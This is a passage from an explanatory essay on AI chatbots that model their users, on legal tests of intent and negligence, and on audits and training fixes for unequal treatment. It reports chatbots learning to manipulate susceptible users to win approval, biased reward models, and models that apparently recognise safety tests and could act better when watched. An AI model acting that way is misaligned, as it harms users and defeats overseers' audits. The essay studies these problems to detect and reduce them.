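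The change that matters most for her instalments is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's amendment to the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It removed disparate impact from the rule, effective July 21, 2026, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports, so the rule now depends on intent rather than effect. The Bureau's 2025 proposal explained that neutral criteria can still be illegal as stand-ins for a protected trait, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people by that trait. A lawsuit in Washington, D.C. seeks to overturn the change, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

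But agencies can't repeal statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015, so workers and tenants can still sue over it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore expects the new credit rule to matter most outside housing, for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Instalment plans for a holiday are also non-housing credit.

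Many states also keep the doctrine. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules against discrimination. The lender Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, partly over claims that its automated student loan decisions had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that "has the effect of" discriminating against workers.

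Her chances of getting the instalments therefore depend on where she lives. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in 2025, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, so she could rely on the approval rates there. Those rates alone wouldn't be enough under the Texas AI act, which requires intent.

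## Who is responsible when nobody clearly intended the harm?

Liability for discrimination under the Texas act depends on whether someone meant to discriminate, and with an emergent user model there may be no such person. Some philosophers would conclude that nobody has manipulated the user either. Others think indifference is enough for manipulation, and several lawyers would judge companies by what they should have foreseen. The language model itself may also have something like an intention.

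### Does manipulation need a manipulator?

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as a hidden influence on another person's decisions, and counts an influence only if someone intends it to be hidden. People know that many causes of their choices lie outside their awareness, but they don't expect others to interfere secretly, and they ought to be able to assume that others won't.

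On this definition, nobody manipulates the woman in version 2 of the travel example, where the assistant infers her low income unprompted and leaves out the direct flight. But part of the reasoning behind the definition supports the opposite conclusion. Susser and colleagues explain that hidden influences work by undermining assumptions people can usually rely on. The woman assumes that the assistant will show her the good flights, and she is wrong whether or not anyone planned the omission.

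The effects of manipulation on each person are hard to establish, so Susser and colleagues concentrate on *manipulative practices*, meaning strategies that "a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation". This test is objective, so a company can't get around it by saying it never considered whether its strategy would manipulate people. But the test still depends partly on intent. If an influence must be hidden intentionally to count as manipulation, a reasonable person who foresees an influence that is hidden by accident is not, strictly speaking, foreseeing manipulation.

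One of Susser and colleagues' examples comes close to user modelling. Uber sent drivers who tried to log off messages saying that they were, for instance, $10 short of an arbitrary earnings goal. Susser and colleagues didn't think this was manipulative, because drivers could see what Uber was doing. They would worry if Uber secretly matched the goals to drivers' unpaid bills. A language model that infers a user's money troubles could learn to do something similar without anyone deciding that it should.

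### Manipulation as indifference

The philosopher Michael Klenk offers an account that fits such cases better. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, first rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden. A father who keeps telling his daughter that her trip to New York will make her parents "sick with fear" is manipulating her in plain sight. In Klenk's account, manipulation has two conditions:

1. The manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method.
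2. The manipulator disregards whether the method shows that person any reasons she may have for doing so.

The first condition still requires an aim to influence, which every company with something to sell has, but it doesn't require the manipulator to want to mislead anyone.

Whether the travel company meets the second condition depends on why it uses the assistant. If it chose the assistant because it sells a lot of tickets, and would have done so even if the assistant hid good flights, the company is indifferent to its customers' reasons. If it wanted customers to see their best options but tested the assistant badly, it made a mistake but was not indifferent. The company's records could help settle this by showing whether it measured only bookings or also checked what customers had been offered.

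Klenk originally called this carelessness. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that he later switched to "indifference" because the older word made people think of lazy manipulators instead of scheming ones. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* looks for manipulation among all non-accidental influences, including those of recommender systems and generative AI. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI makes people without bad intentions more likely to manipulate others unwittingly.

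Klenk doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. Parents often get small children to do things without revealing the reasons, and he suspects this is usually fine. So even if a company was indifferent in his sense, someone still has to explain why its conduct was wrong.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) were interested in manipulation that no designer intends. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, they described four features that a definition of manipulation might include, but didn't settle on one definition. The table applies these features to the chatbot that learned to exploit susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiments, and to the travel assistant in version 2.

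| Feature | What it means | Chatbot that exploits susceptible users | Travel assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour increases the system's reward in training | Yes | Unknown |
| Intent | We can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective | Arguably | Doubtful |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence her | Probably | Yes, if it is trying to influence her |
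| Harm | The person would have been better off without the behaviour | Yes | Yes, but slight |

Carroll and colleagues see problems both with requiring intent and with leaving it out. A system trying out random actions during training might once produce a covert, harmful and well-rewarded reply, and a definition without intent would call this manipulation even if it never happened again. But a definition that requires intent is useful only if someone can measure intent, and researchers haven't agreed on how. The philosopher Marcia Baron takes a middle position on human manipulators. She thinks they need only an aim and recklessness about how they achieve it.

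*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies Carroll and colleagues' idea of intent to the word "purposefully" in the Act's ban on manipulation. On this reading, manipulation is purposeful if it follows a systematic pattern rather than happening by chance. The ban would then cover the chatbot in the experiments even if no employee planned the manipulation.

The idea of an aim is still common in research. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. If the travel assistant leaves out flights only because its training text associates night shifts with cheap tickets, it may have no objective to hide.

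### A test for what a model intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that researchers can calculate. The basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow without water.

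In symbols, an agent that chooses action a intends an outcome O if there is an alternative action a′ for which

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with O fixed as it would have been under a]

where U is the agent's reward. The full definition also lets an agent have several reasons at once, and it excludes any outcome that isn't needed to make the alternative as good.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on users' approval, and a lonely user asks whether to bet his savings on a football match. He approves with probability 0.9 if the chatbot encourages him and 0.4 if it warns him. His approval depends only on whether he feels supported, and he gives it before the match. The chatbot encourages him. To find out what it intends, we fix one outcome at a time and see how good a warning would have been.

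| Outcome fixed as if the chatbot had encouraged him | Expected approval after a warning | As good as encouraging him? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He approves of the reply | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| He feels supported | 0.9 | Yes | Yes, as a means to approval |
| He places the bet | 0.4 | No | No |

So the chatbot intends to make the user feel supported and to win his approval, but it doesn't intend the bet or the loss of his savings. If the developer rewarded the chatbot for each bet, the chatbot would intend the bet, because getting him to bet would be the point of the encouragement.

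Ward and colleagues illustrate a side effect with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire even if someone else were certain to wreck the car. Their definition matches what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also covers almost certain side effects, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. A law that recognised only direct intent to harm would not cover the betting chatbot, and even indirect intent would cover it only if the harm were almost certain.

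The travel assistant is less likely to meet the definition. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its reward. If the assistant was not rewarded for the effects of leaving out flights, there is no such path.

Nobody can read a language model's reward directly from a conversation, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. The tester says in the prompt that an outcome is already guaranteed and checks whether the answer changes. When a user asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it discussed the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 intended to get the user medical help.

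The test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or made it more cautious. User models make this problem worse, because almost any added sentence is also a new cue about the user. For example, a customer who writes "I'll spend $600 whatever you show me" guarantees the outcome, but also gives another hint about her income.

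The behavioural test also covers a very broad range of systems, as Ward and colleagues concede. A thermostat stops heating when the room is already warm, so by this test it intends to warm the room. The test is most convincing for systems that pursue a goal well in many different circumstances, and it is unclear how far language models do this.

If a chatbot met the definition, a court couldn't fine the chatbot. That finding would matter only if the law attributed the model's intention to a company or treated it as evidence. It could matter under the EU AI Act, since the European Commission thinks an AI system can itself pursue the objective of distorting behaviour. It would matter much less under a law like the Texas one, at least until the company learned about the finding and carried on.

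### How opaque AI defeats tests of intent

The lawyer Yavar Bathaee anticipated this gap in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), several years before chatbots became popular. He imagines a trading program whose designer gives it market data, a Twitter account and the goal of making money. The program learns to repost news before and after its trades. Some of the news is false, one share price collapses, and the program profits. Investors sue for market manipulation, which requires intent. The designer truthfully replies that he only asked for profits and was surprised that the program used Twitter at all.

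With older software, a court could look for the purpose in the instructions. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), an appeals court upheld a trader's conviction for placing large orders that he never meant to fill. The programmer testified that the trader wanted software that would act "like a decoy". The income classifier in version 1 would leave similar evidence, but version 2 contains no instruction that would show a purpose.

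Bathaee describes three kinds of legal test that fail for this reason. Some depend on whether a person intended an effect, such as a change in price. Others require the reasons behind a decision, which nobody can give if the program is opaque. A third kind uses intent to determine who may bring a claim, as American constitutional law does with discrimination by the government. Tests of intent tend to appear where penalties are most severe, so he fears that the worst conduct could escape the law if a machine did it.

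Bathaee proposes a sliding scale based on how closely people supervise the AI and how well they can understand it. If a person makes the final decision with the help of an AI she understands, the usual tests of intent still work. If she relies blindly on an opaque one, that may be evidence of wilful blindness. If the AI acts on its own, Bathaee would drop the requirement of intent and ask whether the company was negligent in testing, constraining, deploying or monitoring it. Where an autonomous AI could do serious damage, such as in surgery, he would hold the company liable even if it was careful.

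The travel assistant talks to thousands of customers without a human checking its answers, so Bathaee would probably hold the company to a negligence standard. The company's inability to explain how the assistant works would count against it.

However, language models are less opaque than Bathaee feared. He distinguishes *strong* black boxes, which nobody can analyse even afterwards, from *weak* ones, where people can roughly work out which information mattered. A tester can rerun a conversation without the remark about night shifts, so the assistant is a weak black box at most. This makes its behaviour easier to discover, but it doesn't help establish intent, because nobody had the relevant purpose.

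Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, objects to seeing machines as autonomous and unpredictable. She argues that AI causes harm only through how people apply it, and that the real difficulty is that many people each contribute a little. Her objection fairly applies to the travel example, where someone chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided not to test it.

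### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, accept that AI programs lack human intentions and think the law can manage without them. Courts have long dealt with companies, which have no mind either. The two Yale law professors suggest adapting a pair of old methods:

- The law could *ascribe* an intention, by presuming that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions.
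- The law could apply an *objective standard*. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, it would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use an AI program.

They add that replacing a human agent with an AI should not lower anyone's duty of care. If a travel agent at a desk hid a flight because a customer mentioned night shifts, the agency would find it hard to deny responsibility. Under the proposal, the agency could not deny responsibility when software does the same.

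Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that someone accused of making threats online had some understanding that the messages were threatening. Otherwise, people might keep quiet for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin argue that an AI program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

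That answers the objection only for the program. The company that pays the damages can become more cautious, and its users may lose useful answers as a result. Ayres and Balkin consider the rights of people who want to receive information, but argue that these rights have never justified a stricter test of intent than the speaker's own rights do. This seems right as a point about free speech law, but users could still lose those answers in practice.

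Both of their methods depend on what is foreseeable or reasonable. They would turn many intent-based rules into something close to knowledge-based ones.

### Does published research make the harm foreseeable?

In 2023, Carroll and colleagues could say only that they could not rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers' intent, but they already thought precautions were probably justified. Given the experiments published since then, a provider that still does no checks can hardly claim that the risk was unknown.

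A company could fairly reply that general research doesn't show what its own assistant does. Many of the measured differences were tiny, and the results varied with the model and the cue. A company that knows some chatbots treat some people unfairly might still not foresee that its own will hide flights from night workers.

Negligence law doesn't require the company to foresee that much. It asks whether a reasonable company would have taken a precaution, given the risk as it appeared beforehand. The American judge Learned Hand put this into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden B is smaller than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the size L of the loss:

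B < P × L

Suppose again that customers would lose $2 million if the assistant hid good flights from people who sound poor. A test costs $30,000 and has an 80% chance of finding an existing problem in time to prevent the loss. If the company should put the probability of such a problem at 5%, the test saves an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × $2 million = $80,000, so skipping it is negligent. At 1%, the expected saving is only $16,000, so skipping the test is reasonable. The expected saving equals the cost of the test at a probability of about 1.9%.

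Published research raises the probability that a reasonable company has to assume. A few years ago, 1% might have been a sensible guess. That guess would be hard to defend now for an assistant that sells insurance or gives medical advice, where the possible losses are also much larger. For a chatbot that recommends songs, a company may still reasonably decide not to test for this.

Bathaee would go further for opaque AI that acts on its own. He would ask whether the harm was a foreseeable consequence of deploying such a system without understanding it, which he describes as a question of "conceivability, not foreseeability". That test seems too broad for language models, because almost any bad answer is conceivable.

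Even a negligent company might not have to pay. The customer would have to show that a reasonable test would have found the problem, and the company could argue that it would have tested for the wrong cue. Ordinary negligence law also compensates injuries and damaged property much more readily than lost time or money. The foreseeability argument is therefore more useful to a regulator applying a standard of reasonable care than to a traveller suing over nine hours spent in an airport.

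### How blame divides between provider and deployer

The provider can examine the model's activations, choose the training data and decide what to reward. The deployer usually can't do any of this, but it knows its own products and customers. A provider wouldn't know that the missing flight cost only slightly more than the one on offer.

Ayres and Balkin compare AI companies with the firms that jointly make and sell a consumer product. One company may train the basic model, another may adapt it and a third may offer it to the public. Each should have duties that match its role. Their main example is false accusations in chatbots' answers. They would require designers to take care with training data, test thoroughly, filter out harmful material and keep updating their systems. Designers would also have to warn of heightened risks, but a warning wouldn't excuse a careless design. A company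 that hosts a program for others would have to make it reasonably safe for ordinary use.

Poor communication between the companies is itself a foreseeable cause of harm. Northeastern University's *Who is at fault when systems powered by AI put humans in danger?* (2021) reports that Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues identified four points at which autonomous systems predictably fail. The first is that developers don't tell buyers how a system might fail to recognise objects. A provider makes a similar mistake if it knows its model gives worse answers to people who sound poor and doesn't tell the travel company.

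Applied to the travel assistant, these duties suggest the following division:

| What happened | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The model hides good options in many companies' services | Mainly responsible | Responsible if it ignored complaints or skipped reasonable tests |
| The deployer told the assistant to push expensive tickets, and the model used customers' money worries to do so | Partly responsible if it could have foreseen and reduced this | Mainly responsible |
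| The provider warned of the problem, and the deployer did nothing | Still responsible for any careless design | Mainly responsible |
| The deployer changed the model by training it on customers' ratings | Responsible if it offered this kind of training without safeguards | Mainly responsible |

The second row resembles the voucher tests by Jiang and colleagues. The airline could say that it never asked the model to use a passenger's lack of money, and the provider could say that it never asked anyone to sell vouchers. Both would be right, but either company could have prevented the result. In such cases, many legal systems let an injured person claim the full amount from either company, and the two then divide the cost between themselves. She then doesn't have to prove how much of the harm each company caused, which she could hardly do from a transcript of one conversation.

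A small travel agency shouldn't have the same duties as a large provider. It may be able to afford a few dozen paired test conversations, but not a study of the model's activations. If courts expected the same expertise from everyone, small companies would have to stop using these models or sign contracts they can't check.

### The case for requiring intent

Almost every AI system that talks to people influences them, and often people want it to. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that orders maths exercises to help students learn. The software has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. An effect-based rule against every unequal answer would forbid such software if it adapted to each student.

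Even a rule with exceptions could discourage good tailoring. The easiest way for a provider to avoid complaints about unequal answers is to give everyone the same answer. Women might then get medical advice that suits men better, and people on tight budgets might scroll past business-class fares. Nobody is likely to sue because an answer could have been more helpful, so the law would create much more pressure against tailoring than for it. Requiring intent avoids this problem, because a provider that adapts its answers to help people has no forbidden purpose.

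Intent also matters for fairness, since calling a company a manipulator is a serious accusation. Bathaee partly accepts this argument. He opposes making companies pay for all harm caused by AI, however careful they were, because they can't take precautions against behaviour they can't foresee, and because only large companies could afford the risk.

These arguments are strong against liability without fault, but weaker against a duty of reasonable care. A company that tested its assistant sensibly and missed an odd reaction to one phrase would not be negligent. Reasonable care also leaves room for helpful tailoring. But no court has said how many tests are enough, so cautious companies may still remove tailoring that their users like.

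The law could set different standards for different consequences. It could reserve criminal penalties and the largest fines for companies that meant to exploit people, or that found out what their systems were doing and carried on. Compensation and orders to fix a system could require only a failure to take reasonable care. The travel company in version 1 would face a heavy fine for its income classifier. In version 2, if it had skipped a test that a reasonable company would have run, it would have to put the direct flight back on the list and compensate customers for their losses.

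## What can training and audits do?

A duty of reasonable care is only useful if companies can detect and reduce unequal treatment, and they can now do both to some extent. Testers can compare the model's answers to different users or look for its user model in the activations. Engineers can edit the model's representation of its user while it runs, or train it to answer users the same way whatever they reveal about themselves. Almost anyone can compare answers, but most of the fixes require control of the model.

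### Steering towards what the user has said

The easiest case to repair is when a user has stated a trait but stereotyped hints outweigh it in the model's picture of the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues used their probe's weights to steer models towards the stated group, then measured how likely the models were to end a sentence about the user with each group's name. After steering, the stated group was the most likely ending in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups in all of them. The models' answers also mentioned the stated group more often.

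Steering too strongly ruins the answers. As the researchers increased the strength, the answers mentioned the user's group more and more, until they contained nothing else. Engineers also need a probe for each trait and a suitable strength for each model.

The method largely failed for users who had stated nothing. The researchers steered the models towards the probes' "no information" category. For some traits, this made the models expect the stereotyped group less, but their answers to indirect questions mentioned that group more often, possibly because the probes had learned the category from neutral greetings. Its direction may therefore represent a greeting rather than uncertainty about the user. The method helps least with users like the woman in the travel example, who never states her income.

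### Removing a trait from the activations

Engineers can also subtract a trait. According to *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), they usually find its direction v as they would for steering, from the difference between the average activations for two groups. They then work out how far an activation h points along v and subtract that part:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

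Here v has length 1 and α sets the strength. If h extends 2 units along v, α = 1 reduces that to 0, which erases the trait. With α = 5 the result is −8, which pushes the model hard in the opposite direction.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le tested whether hints about a user's group change a model's recommendations. They had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations on the same topics, with hints associated with a group, such as a food or a hobby, in only one of each pair. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. Hints associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five open models they tested, while hints associated with white users did not change any model's recommendations.

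The difference in activations between the two versions was a useful warning sign. In the groups with strong effects, it correlated with the change in the films, at up to 0.87. When a user dropped hints about two traits at once, the internal signals were largely additive, but the films changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate changes. An auditor who tests one trait at a time therefore can't add the results to predict the combined effect.

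The researchers then removed traits from three of the models. On Qwen3 8B, removing race at α = 5 lowered the share of films that fitted a racial stereotype by up to 13 percentage points, while a random change of the same size did almost nothing. Instructing the model to ignore demographics had a much smaller effect. Judged by the films' plots, removal had up to 9.2 times as much effect as the instruction on Qwen, and on Mistral 7B the instruction sometimes moved the recommendations further towards the hint.

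General ability suffered little. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within 0.6 points of the original at α = 1 and fell by at most 2.8 points at α = 5. Precision was the bigger problem. In 18 tests with hints about two traits, removing one trait significantly reduced the matching stereotypes in only seven, and stereotypes about the other trait stayed the same in just three of those seven. Removing gender from Mistral lowered gendered recommendations by 17 points and did not change racial ones, but removing race from Qwen reduced recommendations linked to age almost as much as those linked to race.

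Treating a trait as a single direction may also be too simple. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) warns that thorough erasure often requires neutralising many dimensions, which can make the remaining representation less useful. In its experiments, removing dimensions beyond a certain point hid the trait only slightly better and did much more damage.

Erasure doesn't always make results fairer. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) reports tests of Llama 3.1 8B on data from question-and-answer sites. On Stack Overflow, one method cut the gap in correct classifications linked to users' display names from 4.5 to 1.5 points but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. On Super User, another method widened the gap from 6.0 to 7.3 points.

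### Training for equal answers across user cues

Engineers have to repeat such edits in every conversation. Training could change the model permanently, but ordinary training can make the problem worse. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) at Meta first trained a small open model, Qwen3 4B, on 10,000 conversations that never mention a person. The resulting model treated groups alike but wasn't very helpful. When they used reinforcement learning to make it more helpful, the gaps in how it treated Black and white people, and men and women, widened.

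Part of the cause was the reward model, which gave the same answer a higher score if the prompt mentioned a white or male person. The chatbot learns to answer two groups differently if the reward model scores a warm tone higher when the prompt mentions one group and a plain list higher when it mentions the other. Adding the same bonus to every answer to a prompt would do no harm, because this kind of training compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the average.

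The most successful remedy works like this:

1. Researchers take two prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as a female and a male patient.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
3. A program rewrites the man's answers to refer to a woman, changing only words such as "he".
4. The reward model scores both sets as answers to the woman's prompt.
5. The researchers repeat steps 3 and 4 the other way round, and add a penalty to the training for any difference in average scores.

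For the woman's prompt, the penalty is

½ × (average score of her answers − average score of his rewritten answers)²

If her answers average 6 and his average 8, the penalty is ½ × 2² = 2. Both sets answer the same prompt, so the gap comes from the answers rather than from the reward model's reaction to the word "female". Training then pulls the lower average up and the higher one down, so equality can come partly from worse answers for the man. On prompts that mention nobody, the new model scored about as well as one with ordinary training. The remedy therefore reduced general helpfulness little, but the man's answers may still have become somewhat worse.

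Demir and colleagues tried four remedies. All slowed the growth of the gaps, but none stopped it. One remedy made the model predict similar next words for both prompts. The model then did well on multiple-choice tests of bias, but in longer answers it inserted short phrases about people's race or gender, and its answers to the two prompts drifted apart. A company that relied on multiple-choice tests could have missed this problem. Another remedy averaged each answer's scores under both prompts, and the model wrote whole paragraphs of unrequested text about demographics.

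The approach also depends on people's judgement. The researchers labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the group should affect the answer, and concede that others could dispute the labels. Hints about income are harder to swap than pronouns. A program can replace "she" with "he", but it can't use a simple list of swaps to change a customer who works night shifts into one who doesn't.

### Rewards that don't depend on the user's approval

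Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot trained on users' ratings can learn to exploit the people who reward bad advice. The obvious remedy is to reward good advice instead of approval.

In the earlier calculation with 2% susceptible users, exploiting them earned 100% approval and giving everyone sound advice earned 98%. An expert who judged the advice itself would reverse these scores. If approval makes up a share w of the reward and the expert's judgement the rest, the totals are:

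- exploiting the susceptible users: w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.98
- giving everyone sound advice: w × 0.98 + (1 − w) × 1

Sound advice scores higher only if w is less than one half, no matter how few users are susceptible. Real scores are messier, so one half isn't a safe threshold. But the calculation shows why adding a little expert judgement to a reward that mostly measures approval may not be enough.

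A program could check whether a travel assistant lists the best flights by price and duration, whoever is asking. Such checks are cheap, but they only work for questions with clear answers. Judging advice about loneliness requires human experts, who are expensive and often disagree.

An independent judge can still react to who the user is. Demir and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models changed which answers they preferred after researchers added a statement such as "I am a woman". A sensible precaution is to show the judge only the user information needed to assess the answer.

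### What these remedies can remove or hide

User models are also useful, particularly for protecting children. If engineers removed age from the activations of a chatbot that helps a ten-year-old with fractions, she might lose the short sentences and pizza-slice examples, along with any extra care about what is suitable for a child. Yan, Wu and Le raise this concern about their own method and don't consider it ready for use as a fairness tool. Training for equal answers can avoid the problem if someone has labelled the requests where age matters. Demir and colleagues included prompts where race or gender was relevant and applied their remedies only to the other prompts. The answers to the relevant prompts kept their quality.

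Another objection is that a model may stop mentioning a trait but continue to act on it. Yan, Wu and Le measured which films the models recommended, but didn't check whether a probe could still find the trait after they tried to remove it. They acknowledge that their method may only hide the trait, and cite Gonen and Goldberg, who found in 2019 that methods for removing gender bias from word representations had mostly hidden it.

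Concealment could also help a company legally. If it trains its chatbot never to write "the user seems to be about ten" in its reasoning, the chatbot may still treat the user as a child, but the company will no longer have a record of that sentence, which could have shown that it knew the user's age. Changing what a model says about users is therefore a poor remedy unless tests show that its behaviour has changed too.

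### The counterfactual audit

A *counterfactual audit* keeps the request fixed, changes only a cue about the user and compares the answers. For n requests, the effect of the cue is the average difference in outcome:

effect = (1/n) × Σ [outcome with cue A − outcome with cue B]

An auditor could test the travel assistant with two versions of a customer's message. In version A, the customer has to swap two night shifts to get away. In version B, she has to move two board meetings. The route, the dates and the rest of the message stay the same. For each version, the auditor would record 1 if the assistant leaves out the best direct flight and 0 if it shows it.

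Small differences take a lot of conversations to find. Suppose the assistant leaves out the flight for 20% of customers with board meetings and 23% of those with night shifts. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number of independent trials needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.77) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

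where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. That makes about 5,900 conversations in total. A difference of 10 points would take only about 290 per group, and a difference of 1 point would take about 25,600. A small agency that can afford 30 conversations per group would reliably notice only something as blatant as a jump from 20% to 53%.

The 2,900 trials must also be independent. An auditor might reach 2,900 by asking 58 questions 50 times each, but answers to the same question tend to be similar. If their correlation is 0.1, the sample is equivalent to only 2,900 / (1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 490, independent trials.

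Comparing matched pairs can reduce the number of tests needed to detect a difference. Suppose the assistant leaves out the flight only for the night worker in 4% of pairs and only for the board member in 1%, and treats both alike in the rest. The difference is still 3 points, but about 430 pairs are enough to detect it. The reduction is smaller if the assistant's answers vary a lot between attempts.

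Auditors should use several kinds of cue, because Weeber and colleagues found that names, statements and past conversations often give different results. But each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so auditors need stricter thresholds or a second round of testing for anything they find.

An average can also conceal harm. If night shifts make the assistant hide flights on ten routes and show more on ten others, the average effect can be zero. Auditors should also report how often the outcome changed in either direction.

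### An outside test of 18 models

Outsiders can also test how readily a model guesses at users. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 questions about subjects such as finance, health care and travel. None contained explicit information about the person asking. The researchers told each model to infer the person's gender, race, class, education and whether they lived in a city. They then calculated how often it named a group instead of saying that it couldn't tell:

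response rate = answers that name a group / all questions

Ideally, models would never guess a user's demographic group. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 named a group almost every time, while GPT-5 hardly ever did. The guesses mostly favoured white, well-educated, high-status city dwellers, and most models guessed men more often than women. In one exception, a model attributed a question about what to know before a cruise to a woman because women supposedly like to plan ahead. Telling the models to abstain eliminated almost all guesses about gender and race, though some models still guessed at education.

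The test is easy to run, but it is weak evidence about user models that emerge unprompted, because the researchers asked for the guesses. A language model may guess only because it was told to, and it may still represent the user's gender internally when it abstains.

Panda and colleagues therefore also compared three models' ordinary answers with those they gave when told the user's gender. The ordinary answers were slightly closer to the answers for the gender the model had guessed. For questions that GPT-4.1 Mini attributed to men, its ordinary answers were an average distance of 0.93 from its answers for men and 0.96 from its answers for women. This gap could arise because the model associates certain subjects with men, even if it assumes nothing about the particular user.

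### Putting activations into words

Auditors with access to a model's internals can use a decoder to interpret its activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained an early decoder to answer plain-language questions about activations, for example about hidden instructions the model had received. Such training requires examples where researchers already know the right answer, but the paired models of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learn without such examples.

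Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave for an earlier study. AI agents had to find out what was wrong with the model. Those that could read the method's descriptions did better, and they could succeed without the training data. That is encouraging for outside auditors, who rarely see a company's training data.

Auditors can also edit a description to test whether what it describes affects the model's output. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed about half the time. An auditor of the travel assistant could change "customer on a tight budget" to "wealthy customer" and see whether the direct flight appears.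 If it did, that would show much more convincingly than the description alone that the inference affects her options.

A decoder may also show whether a test is realistic enough. During safety tests, the decoder's descriptions often indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested even when it hadn't said so, and making the tests more realistic reduced these signs. An assistant that recognises that a customer is invented could treat her better than a real one, so a counterfactual audit might miss the problem.

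However, the descriptions include false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest using them to form hypotheses and checking those hypotheses with other methods, which may require more resources. For user models, a decoder is probably most useful for deciding which cues to test, and auditors should check its suggestions by comparing answers.

### A dashboard for users

Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, a dashboard next to the chat that shows a user what the assistant assumes about her during the conversation, which audits don't do. It displays their probes' readings for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage. The readings begin as "unknown" and change as the user writes. She can click an arrow to fix a reading at 100% or 0%. The system then steers the model's activations to match and writes a new answer.

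In the user study, 19 people asked for advice about an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Nearly half discovered biased answers. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary with his socioeconomic status set to low and got an eight-day plan. Three found that answers became more detailed when they set the gender to male. Participants strongly wanted to see the user model (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to have the controls (6.0), but five felt uncomfortable about the chatbot's guesses, and seven worried about their privacy.

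Averaged over the conversations, the readings were right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women. The system repeatedly suggested dresses to one man because it had misclassified him as a woman. He would have been happy with stereotypical advice for men, so removing gender from the model would not have given him what he wanted.

The study was small, its participants were mostly highly educated, and its chatbot is now very old. Garg found that word counts do about as well as these probes, so it is also unclear whether the readings reflect the chatbot's model of the user or just the user's wording. The controls are more informative because users can see the answer change, but steering may alter more than the labelled trait.

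With such a control, the woman booking a flight to Honolulu could set her status to high and see whether the direct flight appears, a comparison she can't otherwise make. But to show her the reading, the company would have to estimate her income deliberately, which counts as profiling on either interpretation of EU law. In the United States, a reading of "child, 92%" could give a chatbot company the knowledge that triggers duties towards children.

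### Which inferences users accept

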